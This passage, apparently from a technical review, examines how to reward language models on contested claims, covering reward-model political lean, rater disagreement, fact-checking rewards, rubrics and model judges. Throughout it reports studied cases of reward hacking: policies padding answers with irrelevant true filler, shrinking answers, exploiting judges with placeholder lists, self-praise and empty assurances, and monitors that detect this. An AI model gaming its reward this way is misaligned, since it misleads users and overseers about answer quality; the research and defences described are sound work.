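Alternatively, true claims may be more common on one political side. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a model trained to respect evidence will reject climate-change denial and falsehoods about vaccines, which are more common on the far right. His essay contains no new test and cites the result of Fulay and colleagues as support, so it can't independently explain that result. The argument also doesn't explain the reversal on taxes, and it has little bearing on statements such as "the minimum wage should rise", which facts alone can't make true.

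The models might instead have picked up on style, for example if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often. Fulay and colleagues checked this with a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the dataset of facts written by language models, but no clear relationship on the other three datasets. This simple model could have missed subtler features of style.

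Later studies have not settled the matter. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Means Left* that larger chatbots agreed more with left-leaning parties on a German voting-advice questionnaire, which is consistent with the effect of size but does not establish its cause. Elle compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans and found no simple lean to the left. The models came closest to people from the South with less formal education. Both Elle and Fulay's team tested UltraRM and an OpenAssistant reward model, so a reward model's apparent politics depends partly on the test. None of these later studies repeated the training on facts. Until someone does, a designer who rewards truth on settled questions should check the reward model on unsettled ones by scoring matched statements from both sides before training the policy.

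### What a designer can do

Raters need the relevant evidence as well as credentials. For the employment statement, they could be labour economists who have the cited studies and enough time to read them. They should say whether the studies support the answer's conclusion, which they can judge, rather than whether the conclusion is true. The reward model needs the same material as input. The check that Chandna and colleagues ran on the truncated stories is easy to repeat by asking a strong language model whether the grader's input contains enough information to decide the question.

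Some items should not go to raters. Someone reading a forecast of next year's unemployment, for example, can judge only whether its reasoning is sensible. A designer can find less obvious cases by offering a "can't judge" option and by repeating some comparisons later with the order swapped or the wording changed. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that such checks miss differences between raters who each consistently apply their own meaning of the criterion, as two people might with "living wage". Removing these items from the rating data is not enough, because a reward model scores any answer, including answers to questions its raters never saw. The designer also has to remove the prompts from the policy's training or send them to another grader.

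When informed raters still disagree, the designer should keep all their ratings. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, then storing the ratings by approach. This would show whether a 60–40 split comes from two schools of thought. The designer can then also reward answers that both schools approve.

Keeping the votes does not show which raters are right. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three classifiers to label posts as hateful, offensive or normal. One learned from majority votes, one from vote shares and one from each rater separately. All three were about 80% accurate on posts where raters agreed and 55 to 58% accurate where they didn't. Accuracy assumes one correct label per post, which is in dispute here, so the classifiers' confidence is more informative. When the classifiers were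 wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, their average confidence was 0.71 for the one trained on majority votes, 0.65 for the one trained on vote shares and 0.50 for the one trained on separate raters.

A designer can make the reward more cautious by giving close votes less influence. One simple weight is the winning share minus the losing share, which is 0.2 for a 60–40 split and 0.98 for 99–1. In GRPO, the designer has to apply this weight to the advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel any weight applied to all of the group's rewards.

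## Checking claims against sources

Human raters usually judge a whole answer at once, often without the relevant evidence. A grader can instead split the answer into single claims and look each one up, so that the reward depends on documents instead of the raters' approval. This method suits facts that reliable documents record, but it is harder to use when the documents disagree, as they do about how the minimum wage affects employment. Even on uncontested facts, the model being trained can raise its score without becoming more accurate.

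### From an answer to a score

Several of the methods below use VeriScore, a 2024 tool that checks an answer in three steps. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims, so that "The federal minimum wage is $7.25 and last rose in 2009" becomes two. A search engine retrieves pages about each claim. A language model then compares the claim with those pages and labels it supported or unsupported.

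These steps are noisy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The label "unsupported" also covers both false claims and true claims whose evidence the search missed.

If an answer contains $T$ claims and $S$ of them are supported, the usual scores are

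$$P=\frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is precision, the share of claims that are supported. $R_K$ is recall against $K$, the number of correct facts a full answer should contain. F1@K combines them and is high only if both are high.

A simpler, all-or-nothing reward is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. A claim that no document mentions does not lower the reward.

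FactGRPO, a method described below, uses a weighted sum:

$$r=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu w$$

The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and $w$ is 1 if a model judge rates the answer above one from a reference model and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims. The search finds evidence for eight, evidence against one and nothing about the last. The table compares this answer with three alternatives, using $K=20$ and only the first term of the FactGRPO reward.

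| Answer | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 | All-or-nothing | S/(T+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, eight supported | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.73 |
| The same answer without the two unsupported claims | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.89 |
| One safe claim | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The original ten claims plus ten true, irrelevant ones | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.86 |

Precision and the all-or-nothing reward favour short answers, because a single safe claim gets full marks and every further claim risks lowering the reward. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting a document, independently of the others, a ten-claim answer earns the all-or-nothing reward 60% of the time and a twenty-claim answer 36% of the time.

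F1@K rewards padding until the answer has $K$ supported claims. In the table, adding ten irrelevant facts raises the score far more than removing the two bad claims. The score also depends heavily on $K$. With $K=10$, the original answer would score 0.80 instead of 0.53. The FactGRPO term also rewards padding, but less. Adding the ten irrelevant facts to the cleaned-up answer would raise the term from 0.89 to 0.95.

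### What the main methods reported

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the FactGRPO reward. It uses a version of VeriScore sped up from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds, which made it practical to use during training. Across six sets of questions, training raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0. A model judge rated the trained model's answers better than the original's 54.4% of the time.

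That version had no separate bonus for detail ($\lambda=0$). When the researchers rewarded precision and detail but not the judge's preference, precision reached 74.5% and the number of supported claims reached 38.3, but the judge preferred the trained model only 36.9% of the time. The model had added general, true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

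The all-or-nothing reward comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). Its grader skips the splitting step and compares the whole answer with retrieved passages. On Qwen3-8B, another small open model, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with this reward and to 40.6% with VeriScore's. A general measure of answer quality fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore's. In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

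This selectivity depended on the weight of the KL penalty. At 0.003, the model's answers stayed informative, but at 0.001, it got the reward by giving very short ones.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did the searching before training instead of during it. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from the original model and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims became a checklist. During training, the policy earned reward for covering the checklist and for getting the items it covered right. A separate model, trained on the checked claims, scored the truthfulness of the whole answer without searching. It took about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 11 for VeriScore.

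Tests show why the reward needed both parts. On one benchmark, the original 14-billion-parameter model had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.44. Rewarding only the checklist left these almost unchanged, at 0.68 and 0.42. Rewarding only truthfulness raised precision to 0.72 but cut recall to 0.37. The best combination reached a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.55. The checklist contains only facts that the original model already produced, so this method trains the policy to state facts it has already learned and does not teach it new ones.

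Calibration-aware generation uses the same kind of checking, but to prepare training examples rather than to compute a reward. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, ran VeriScore on each step of a model's reasoning and marked the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to keep only what came from reliable steps, and the model learned to produce both the marks and the trimmed answer. Average F1@K on five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also checks reasoning sentence by sentence, but adds the average result to a reward for a correct final answer. This reward requires a known answer, which the employment statement lacks.

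Checking every claim in an answer takes a lot of work. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model, the policy, writes the answer, and a second model, the critic, picks out one claim that is likely to be wrong. An external checker looks up only that claim. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed. A perfect critic would pick a false claim whenever the answer contained one, so one check per answer would give the policy the same reward as checking every claim and rewarding only answers with no errors.

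For eight-sentence biographies, this method raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 0.653 to 0.889 with 77,000 checks. Checking every claim raised it to 0.867 with 439,000 checks. The critic has to keep learning, as Wu and colleagues found when they froze it in a test on a smaller model. Precision was slightly higher with the frozen critic than with a learning one (0.825 instead of 0.817), but the policy achieved this by saying less. Correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 in the original model to 17.8 with the frozen critic and rose to 21.6 with the learning critic. The checker's verdicts also matter, since replacing them with random ones left the policy slightly worse than before training.

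### Do the gains survive a fair comparison?

These results are hard to compare because the researchers used different models, questions and scoring tools. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. They began by rebuilding each method to match its original setup as closely as they could.

| Method | What it rewards | Reported result | Reproduced result |
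|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher precision, in ranked pairs | 5.6 points better on biographies than standard training; preferred to it 51.2% of the time | 2.6 points better; preferred 37.7% of the time |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences that pass fact checks | F1@100 up 24.8 points for a small model | Down 2.6 points when retrained without part of the original data; a larger released model was up 2.7 |
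| KnowRL | Correct short answers, refusals and accurate reasoning | Accuracy on attempted questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7%, while refusing 93% of questions |
| FactGRPO | The weighted sum above | Biography precision up 21.2 points | Up 1.1 points with about a tenth of the training |
| FAITH | Answers suited to what the model seems to know | Precision up 1.2 points, without its final retrieval stage | Up 0.3 points |

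FLAME's improvement in factuality held up at about half the reported size, but its claim of no loss in helpfulness did not. KnowRL's reported gain also reappeared, but it means little because the score does not count refusals and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the same two sets of short questions and two sets of long ones. None substantially outperformed the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 0.374 against 0.351, because it answered in a few words and averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography. FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342 after irrelevant claims were excluded. The increase was statistically significant when $K$ was 20 but not when it was 23. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO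 lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25.

The rewards also ranked the answers differently. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers above FLAME's. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest only because all the others failed its format check.

The comparison does not prove that the full training recipes fail, because the team trained each method only once, adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and ran FactGRPO for 400 steps instead of about 3,700. Luo and colleagues had also retested two of the rewards for comparison with their own method. The VeriScore and all-or-nothing rewards each raised average F1@K by more than 6 points on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, neither raised it by more than 0.2 points, and three of the four results were no better than the original model. F1@K penalizes short answers, so it may hide some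 of the precision gained from the all-or-nothing reward. Still, designers can't assume that a gain reported on one model will carry over to another.

### Reward for true but irrelevant claims

Amatya and colleagues call a claim filler if the evidence supports it but it doesn't address the prompt. For every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler. For biographies, between 178 and 223 of 490 answers contained it, depending on the method.

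When prompted for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil and named some famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual term. When prompted about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.

These answers came from a training run that left out the relevance term by mistake. Amatya and colleagues restored it and trained again but measured no improvement. The term can add at most 0.1 to the reward, and it added about 0.03 on average, so a policy can get far more reward by listing safe facts. The lack of improvement conflicts with the original FactGRPO experiments, in which the same term raised the judge's preference for the trained model from 43.5% to 54.4%. The shorter training may explain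 the difference.

The results don't establish that training taught the models to pad, because the untrained model padded too. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 7 points for the untrained model and 4 for FactGRPO. On more varied questions, it lowered precision by 13 points for the untrained model and 15 for FactGRPO. The safer conclusion is that these rewards give credit for filler and fail to remove it.

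The share of answers with filler is probably also too high. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the automatic "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. They also confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. A policy trained on these labels would lose reward for many true claims, especially obscure ones that a search is likely to miss.

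A designer can check relevance before counting claims, so that filler earns no reward, and track the number of claims and refusals alongside the score. A small bonus for relevance works less well, because a policy can make up for losing it by adding more filler.

### When the sources disagree

One official page is enough to label the statement that the federal minimum wage is $7.25, as long as the page is current. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected their documents before training began, and a cache like that can go out of date. A search can confirm only what forecasters have said about next year's unemployment, and only the supporting facts on whether the minimum wage should rise.

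A search on the employment statement returns studies on both sides, so the label depends on which ones the grader sees. Even for biographies, where most facts are undisputed, Amatya and colleagues found that changing the source mattered more than changing the training method. When they checked claims against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers, and their ranking changed.

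The way a grader searches can also favour one side. For each prompt, Chen, Asai and colleagues searched the web for documents using the text of an existing answer, taken from conversations with OpenAI models. If that answer said that minimum wage rises reduce employment, the search would probably find more pages supporting that claim. They instruct the grader to treat the search results as the factual baseline and to list wrong causal claims as errors. An answer that reported no effect on employment could then score 0 because of the search. Training against a critic could make this worse, because the critic earns reward by finding whichever claims the checker will reject.

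A grader that sees evidence from both sides needs a rule for combining it. The reproducibility study's human checkers marked a claim "cannot tell" when the evidence conflicted, which the study counted as unsupported. Under a precision reward, a definite yes or no about employment therefore loses credit for one claim out of ten, the same as a wrong date, and a policy can make up the loss with filler. Under the all-or-nothing reward, either answer can lose the whole reward, while a vague answer that contradicts no source receives all of it.

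*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more explicit rule. A model scores each source by estimating the probability that it supports the answer's reasoning and subtracting the probability that it contradicts that reasoning. The reward uses the score furthest from zero. Suppose three studies score +0.7, +0.6 and −0.8 for the claim that a moderate rise reduces employment. The result is −0.8, so the claim counts as contradicted. If the search finds one more study, scoring +0.9, the result changes to +0.9. The average, which Tamo and colleagues also report, would move only from +0.17 to +0.35. The average is steadier, but it gives every study equal weight.

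With this reward, the share of a small model's correct legal answers that were strongly supported by the evidence rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. But the questions came from a bar exam with known answers, and support was measured the same way as in training, so the result is only weak evidence of how the rule would work in a real dispute.

A designer has at least three other options for contested claims. None of them was tested on a disputed question in these experiments, so the evidence for each is limited to reasoning about how it would work and results on settled factual questions.

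The reward should favor accurate attribution. The grader can check "this study found a fall in teenage employment" without deciding whether the minimum wage reduces employment in general. It needs the study itself, because a search summary may omit the size of the effect or the group it applies to. It must also accept an attribution only if a source supports it. The all-or-nothing grader counts a wrong source as an error, but it could pass an invented study because no document contradicts it.

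An answer can describe each source it cites accurately and still mislead by leaving others out. Suppose a review lists six studies that find job losses and six that find little or no effect. An answer that correctly reports only the six that find losses has perfect precision and a recall of 0.5 against the full list, the same recall as an answer that reports three from each side. A designer could calculate recall for each side and reward the lower figure, which would be 0 for the one-sided answer and 0.5 for the balanced one. This adapts the checklist of Li and colleagues, but the list has to come from a literature review, because a checklist built from the model's own answers would repeat any one-sidedness in them.

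**The designer can weight sources by quality**, since a careful study should count for more than a newspaper column. But when the sources are all studies, their quality is part of the dispute. In the example with three studies, equal weights give an average of +0.17. If the designer gives the study scoring −0.8 three times the weight of the others, the average becomes −0.22 and the claim changes from supported to contradicted. The designer's choice of weights can therefore determine the verdict before the policy answers. Weighting is easier to defend for excluding retracted papers and unsourced pages than for ranking serious studies.

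The grader could label a contested claim as disputed, withhold credit from a flat verdict on it, and give credit to an accurate statement that the evidence is divided. If the grader only left disputed claims out of the score, an answer with eight supported claims and two disputed ones would have a precision of 8/8, and the policy could assert either side without penalty. The label would also be noisy. In the reproducibility study, the two human checkers agreed only 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim, and most of the claims they checked were about people's lives.

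Attribution is the best starting point for the employment statement, because checking the source can reveal that an answer misreported a study. The disputed label is also useful for the answer's overall verdict. Neither can show whether the answer weighed the studies well, since two answers can report the same findings accurately and draw different conclusions.

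## Grading reasoning and open-ended answers with rubrics and model judges

A grader has to follow an argument to reward an answer for weighing the studies well, so in practice the grader is usually a model. A designer can simply ask this model judge for a mark out of ten. A rubric replaces that question with several narrower ones, so the designer can at least see what answers are rewarded for.

### From a rubric to a reward

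For each prompt, the designer writes $k$ criteria and gives criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$. The judge returns a verdict $c_j$ on each one, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing a response's weighted score by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

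The table below uses the same weights to score two invented answers to the question "Does a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduce employment?" The thin answer cites one study that finds job losses and one that finds little effect, then says the evidence is mixed. The one-sided answer defines its terms and gives several estimates of job losses, then says that economists who disagree compared the wrong places and that the question is settled.

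| Criterion | Weight | Thin answer | One-sided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a study that finds job losses and a study that finds little or no effect | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Draws no conclusion stronger than the evidence allows | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Says what "moderate" and "employment" mean | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why economists' estimates differ | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the size of at least one estimate | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
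| Reward | | 1.9/3.6 = 0.53 | 1.7/3.6 = 0.47 |

The thin answer wins narrowly, but small changes to the rubric reverse the result. With equal weights, the one-sided answer wins by 0.60 to 0.40. If the designer splits the first criterion in two, with 0.5 for citing each kind of study, the one-sided answer gets half the credit for balance and also wins, with a score of 0.61. To reward balance, a criterion must give no credit unless the answer presents both sides.

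A rubric for a medical question can include "names the right diagnosis", but this rubric, for a contested question, has no criterion for the right conclusion. A designer who added "concludes that employment falls" would train the model to say so whether or not it was true.

### Do rubrics make answers more accurate?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge. They compared the trained model with one trained on the same judge's overall scores out of ten. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative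 gains, so a rise from 30.0% to 32.1% would count as 7%.

In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of using the weighted sum. This avoided tuning the weights but made the reward harder to inspect.

The GPQA-Diamond gain is an increase in correct answers to questions that have a correct answer. The HealthBench gain is harder to interpret. The score measures how many of the physicians' criteria an answer meets, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the 31% gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. Neither test included questions that experts dispute.

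The rubrics also took much of their content from the reference answers. In a further experiment on HealthBench prompts, rubrics written from reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them and 23.9% for plain marks. Rubrics written without reference answers thus kept about two thirds of the improvement over plain marks, which is encouraging for the employment statement. But a model writing a medical rubric can draw on settled medicine from its training data. On a disputed question, it might write criteria that favor whichever side its training data covers more.

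### How a policy exploits a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked a training judge against three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria the judge had newly started to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three models rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. Before training, the same judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. That figure was a poor predictor of the rise because training kept producing the kinds of answers the judge graded wrongly. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend.

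The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In another 35%, it credited something the answer hadn't said, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the required one. A judge could make any of these mistakes on the balance criterion in the employment rubric. If it counts the one-sided answer's dismissal of other economists as a citation of their work, that answer's reward rises from 0.47 to 0.75.

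A stronger judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it couldn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

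The balance of the criteria is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics, while those that require it to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. A policy can score higher on such a rubric by adding material, much as it can raise a factuality score with filler. The evidence is a correlation, and the researchers did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. Still, a designer can easily add up the two kinds of weight before training. In the employment rubric, only the pitfall criterion, which carries a quarter of the total weight, penalizes anything the answer says.

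Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled some answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This difference shrinks as training works. It stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score kept rising until the end of training. The measure can show that the policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not whether those criteria are the right ones.

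### When one judge's score rises and another's falls

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence on prompts from outside the training set. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same test answers. On medical prompts, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2% while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, widening the gap from 29 points to 44. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

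A gap alone would prove little, because one judge may simply be more generous. Suppose each judge's average score at training step $t$ is the true quality $Q(t)$ plus a constant bias:

$$P(t)=Q(t)+b_P \qquad G(t)=Q(t)+b_G$$

$P$ is the training judge's score and $G$ is the stronger judge's. If their errors, $b_P$ and $b_G$, are constant, the difference $P(t)-G(t)$ is always $b_P-b_G$, so the two scores rise and fall together. For example, if quality goes from 50 to 55, the score from a judge that always adds 10 points goes from 60 to 65, and the score from one that always subtracts 5 goes from 45 to 50. If one score rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error must have changed during training.

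The argument doesn't establish which judge is wrong. A judge with a fixed preference can make larger or smaller errors as the answers change. If the stronger judge takes off a point for every hundred words, its scores will fall as the answers get longer, even if they are no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this limit and looked for other evidence. They found that nearly all of the training judge's errors gave undeserved credit, and that answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. On science prompts, every late answer ran to the maximum length. This evidence makes a real decline in quality the more likely explanation.

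Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the ambiguity by adding a bias themselves. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as a certain layout or self-praise. The bonus rule never changed, but the average bonus rose from near zero towards 0.5 as the policy learned to produce the feature.

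The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Its HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On each of the two datasets, the policy exploited a feature sooner if good answers tended to contain it. Only three runs per dataset support this pattern, but it suggests a risk for the employment statement. Good answers often contain numerical estimates, so a policy could quickly learn to exploit a judge that gives too much credit for numbers.

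The same study tested an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its best version compared early answers with late ones and located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. A designer without such an agent can read high-scoring answers from early and late in training side by side.

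### Changing or repairing the rubric

Rubric Dropout leaves random criteria out of the reward at each training step. All the answers in a GRPO group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward on steps that omit it. If two criteria test for the same thing, dropping each independently half the time removes both only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which further raised the score given by the stronger judge.

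Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science prompts. Scores still fell after their peak, though less steeply. Without dropout, the policy's scores peaked at 31.2% on medical prompts and 67.5% on science prompts, so stopping early would have produced better answers than continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is most useful to a designer who can't check scores often enough to find the peak.

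Dropout could also do harm on contested statements. If a training step omits the balance criterion from the employment rubric, the one-sided answer wins by 0.65 to 0.35. A designer who uses dropout should probably exempt the criteria that protect balance and accuracy.

A designer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a deliberately poor answer that met every criterion. If a second model confirmed the defect, a third revised the rubric so that the poor answer lost credit. The process ran for up to seven rounds. Grading with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the unrevised rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Policies trained with the revised rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, although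 another model judge marked those tests.

For the employment statement, this process could reveal that a rubric gives full marks to an answer that cites one weak study from one side and six strong ones from the other. But this works only if the second model recognizes the defect. If that model is biased towards one side of the dispute, the process could change the rubric to give lower scores to good answers from the other side.

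### Grading the reasoning itself

If a designer can't check the conclusion, it is natural to reward sound reasoning instead. A process reward model is a grader trained to score each step of an argument. To score the whole argument, some designers use the last step's score, treating it as the chance of eventual success, while others use the lowest step score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the main drawback is needing a correctness label for every step, whereas a grader of final answers needs only one per answer.

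Suppose an answer on the employment statement has four steps: a study compared neighbouring counties, jobs fell by 2% where the wage rose, the rise caused the fall, and so moderate rises reduce employment. A grader with access to the study can check the first two steps. The third depends on whether the counties make a fair comparison, and the fourth is the disputed statement itself. If the steps score 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and the answer is given its lowest step score, it gets 0.4. An answer that stopped after the second step would get 1, although it never addresses the question.

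In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of this in mathematics. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. When the reward was the lowest score given to any step, the policy learned to write one harmless opening sentence and no mathematics. The reward reached its maximum while accuracy fell to zero.

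Under a grader that used the last step's score, the policy wrote elaborate solutions that were nearly all wrong. To find out how much of its gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training and fell back to 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that vanished was

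$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

Much of the other 57%, which survived rephrasing, must also have come from something other than correct mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%. The test is easy to repeat on answers about employment, since rewriting an answer in plainer words and scoring it again doesn't require knowing the right conclusion. A large drop in the score would show that the policy had been earning reward for its wording.

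Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this weakness. *EST-PRM* (2026) compared five step graders on 4,687 mathematical solutions and found that the grader that was most accurate on unaltered solutions could be less robust than others to changes that did not affect correctness.

A designer can train a judge to find errors by inserting flaws into sound proofs. The labels are reliable because the designer knows where each flaw is. Tiwari and colleagues similarly recommend training step graders on deliberately altered solutions. The same method could work for arguments about employment. For instance, a designer could change a careful "is associated with" to "causes" without having to settle how the minimum wage affects employment. The judge might still miss subtler errors from a policy that has learned to evade it. The designer would also need original arguments that people agree are sound, which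 are harder to find in economics than in mathematics.

Another approach uses no judge. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, reward the policy's reasoning according to how probable it makes a reference answer. If the policy gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3 after one line of reasoning and 0.8 after another, the second earns more. The method matched or surpassed training with a model-based checker on several tests of general knowledge and science. But it still needs a reference answer, and it can give too little credit to a correct answer that is worded differently, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*. For the employment statement, the policy would learn whatever reasoning makes the reference answer seem likely, whether that answer is "yes" or "no".

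### Can a judge rank work without an answer key?

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) describes an experiment in which the reward was a judge model's estimate of the probability that the answer to "Is the answer correct?" was yes. The judge was given a grade-school mathematics problem and a solution, but no answer key. At first, the policy's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from known answers.

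With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that earned high scores from the judge. Giving the judge the correct answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse. For contested statements, those answers would have to come from settled questions, such as what a particular study found. It is unclear how well this would prevent the same failure on open questions, because all the problems in the experiment were of the same kind.

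Grade-school mathematics is also easy for a judge to work out for itself. Research proposals are more like contested statements, because judging them means weighing incomplete evidence. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*) and found two newer models near chance and one below it.

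With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The best model's result is barely distinguishable from chance, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges worse than chance. The human figure also shows that people often disagree with the labels. Even so, newer models did not do better, so a designer can't assume that the latest model will judge open-ended work well.

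Judges tend to look more capable when one of the two answers is known to be worse. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, tested judges on practitioner-approved medical answers paired with deliberately altered versions, and found that rubrics improved the accuracy of judges of every size. A designer working on the employment statement should test the judge on pairs of serious answers that labour economists have ranked, as well as on pairs in which one answer has been deliberately altered.

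### Why panels help less than their size suggests

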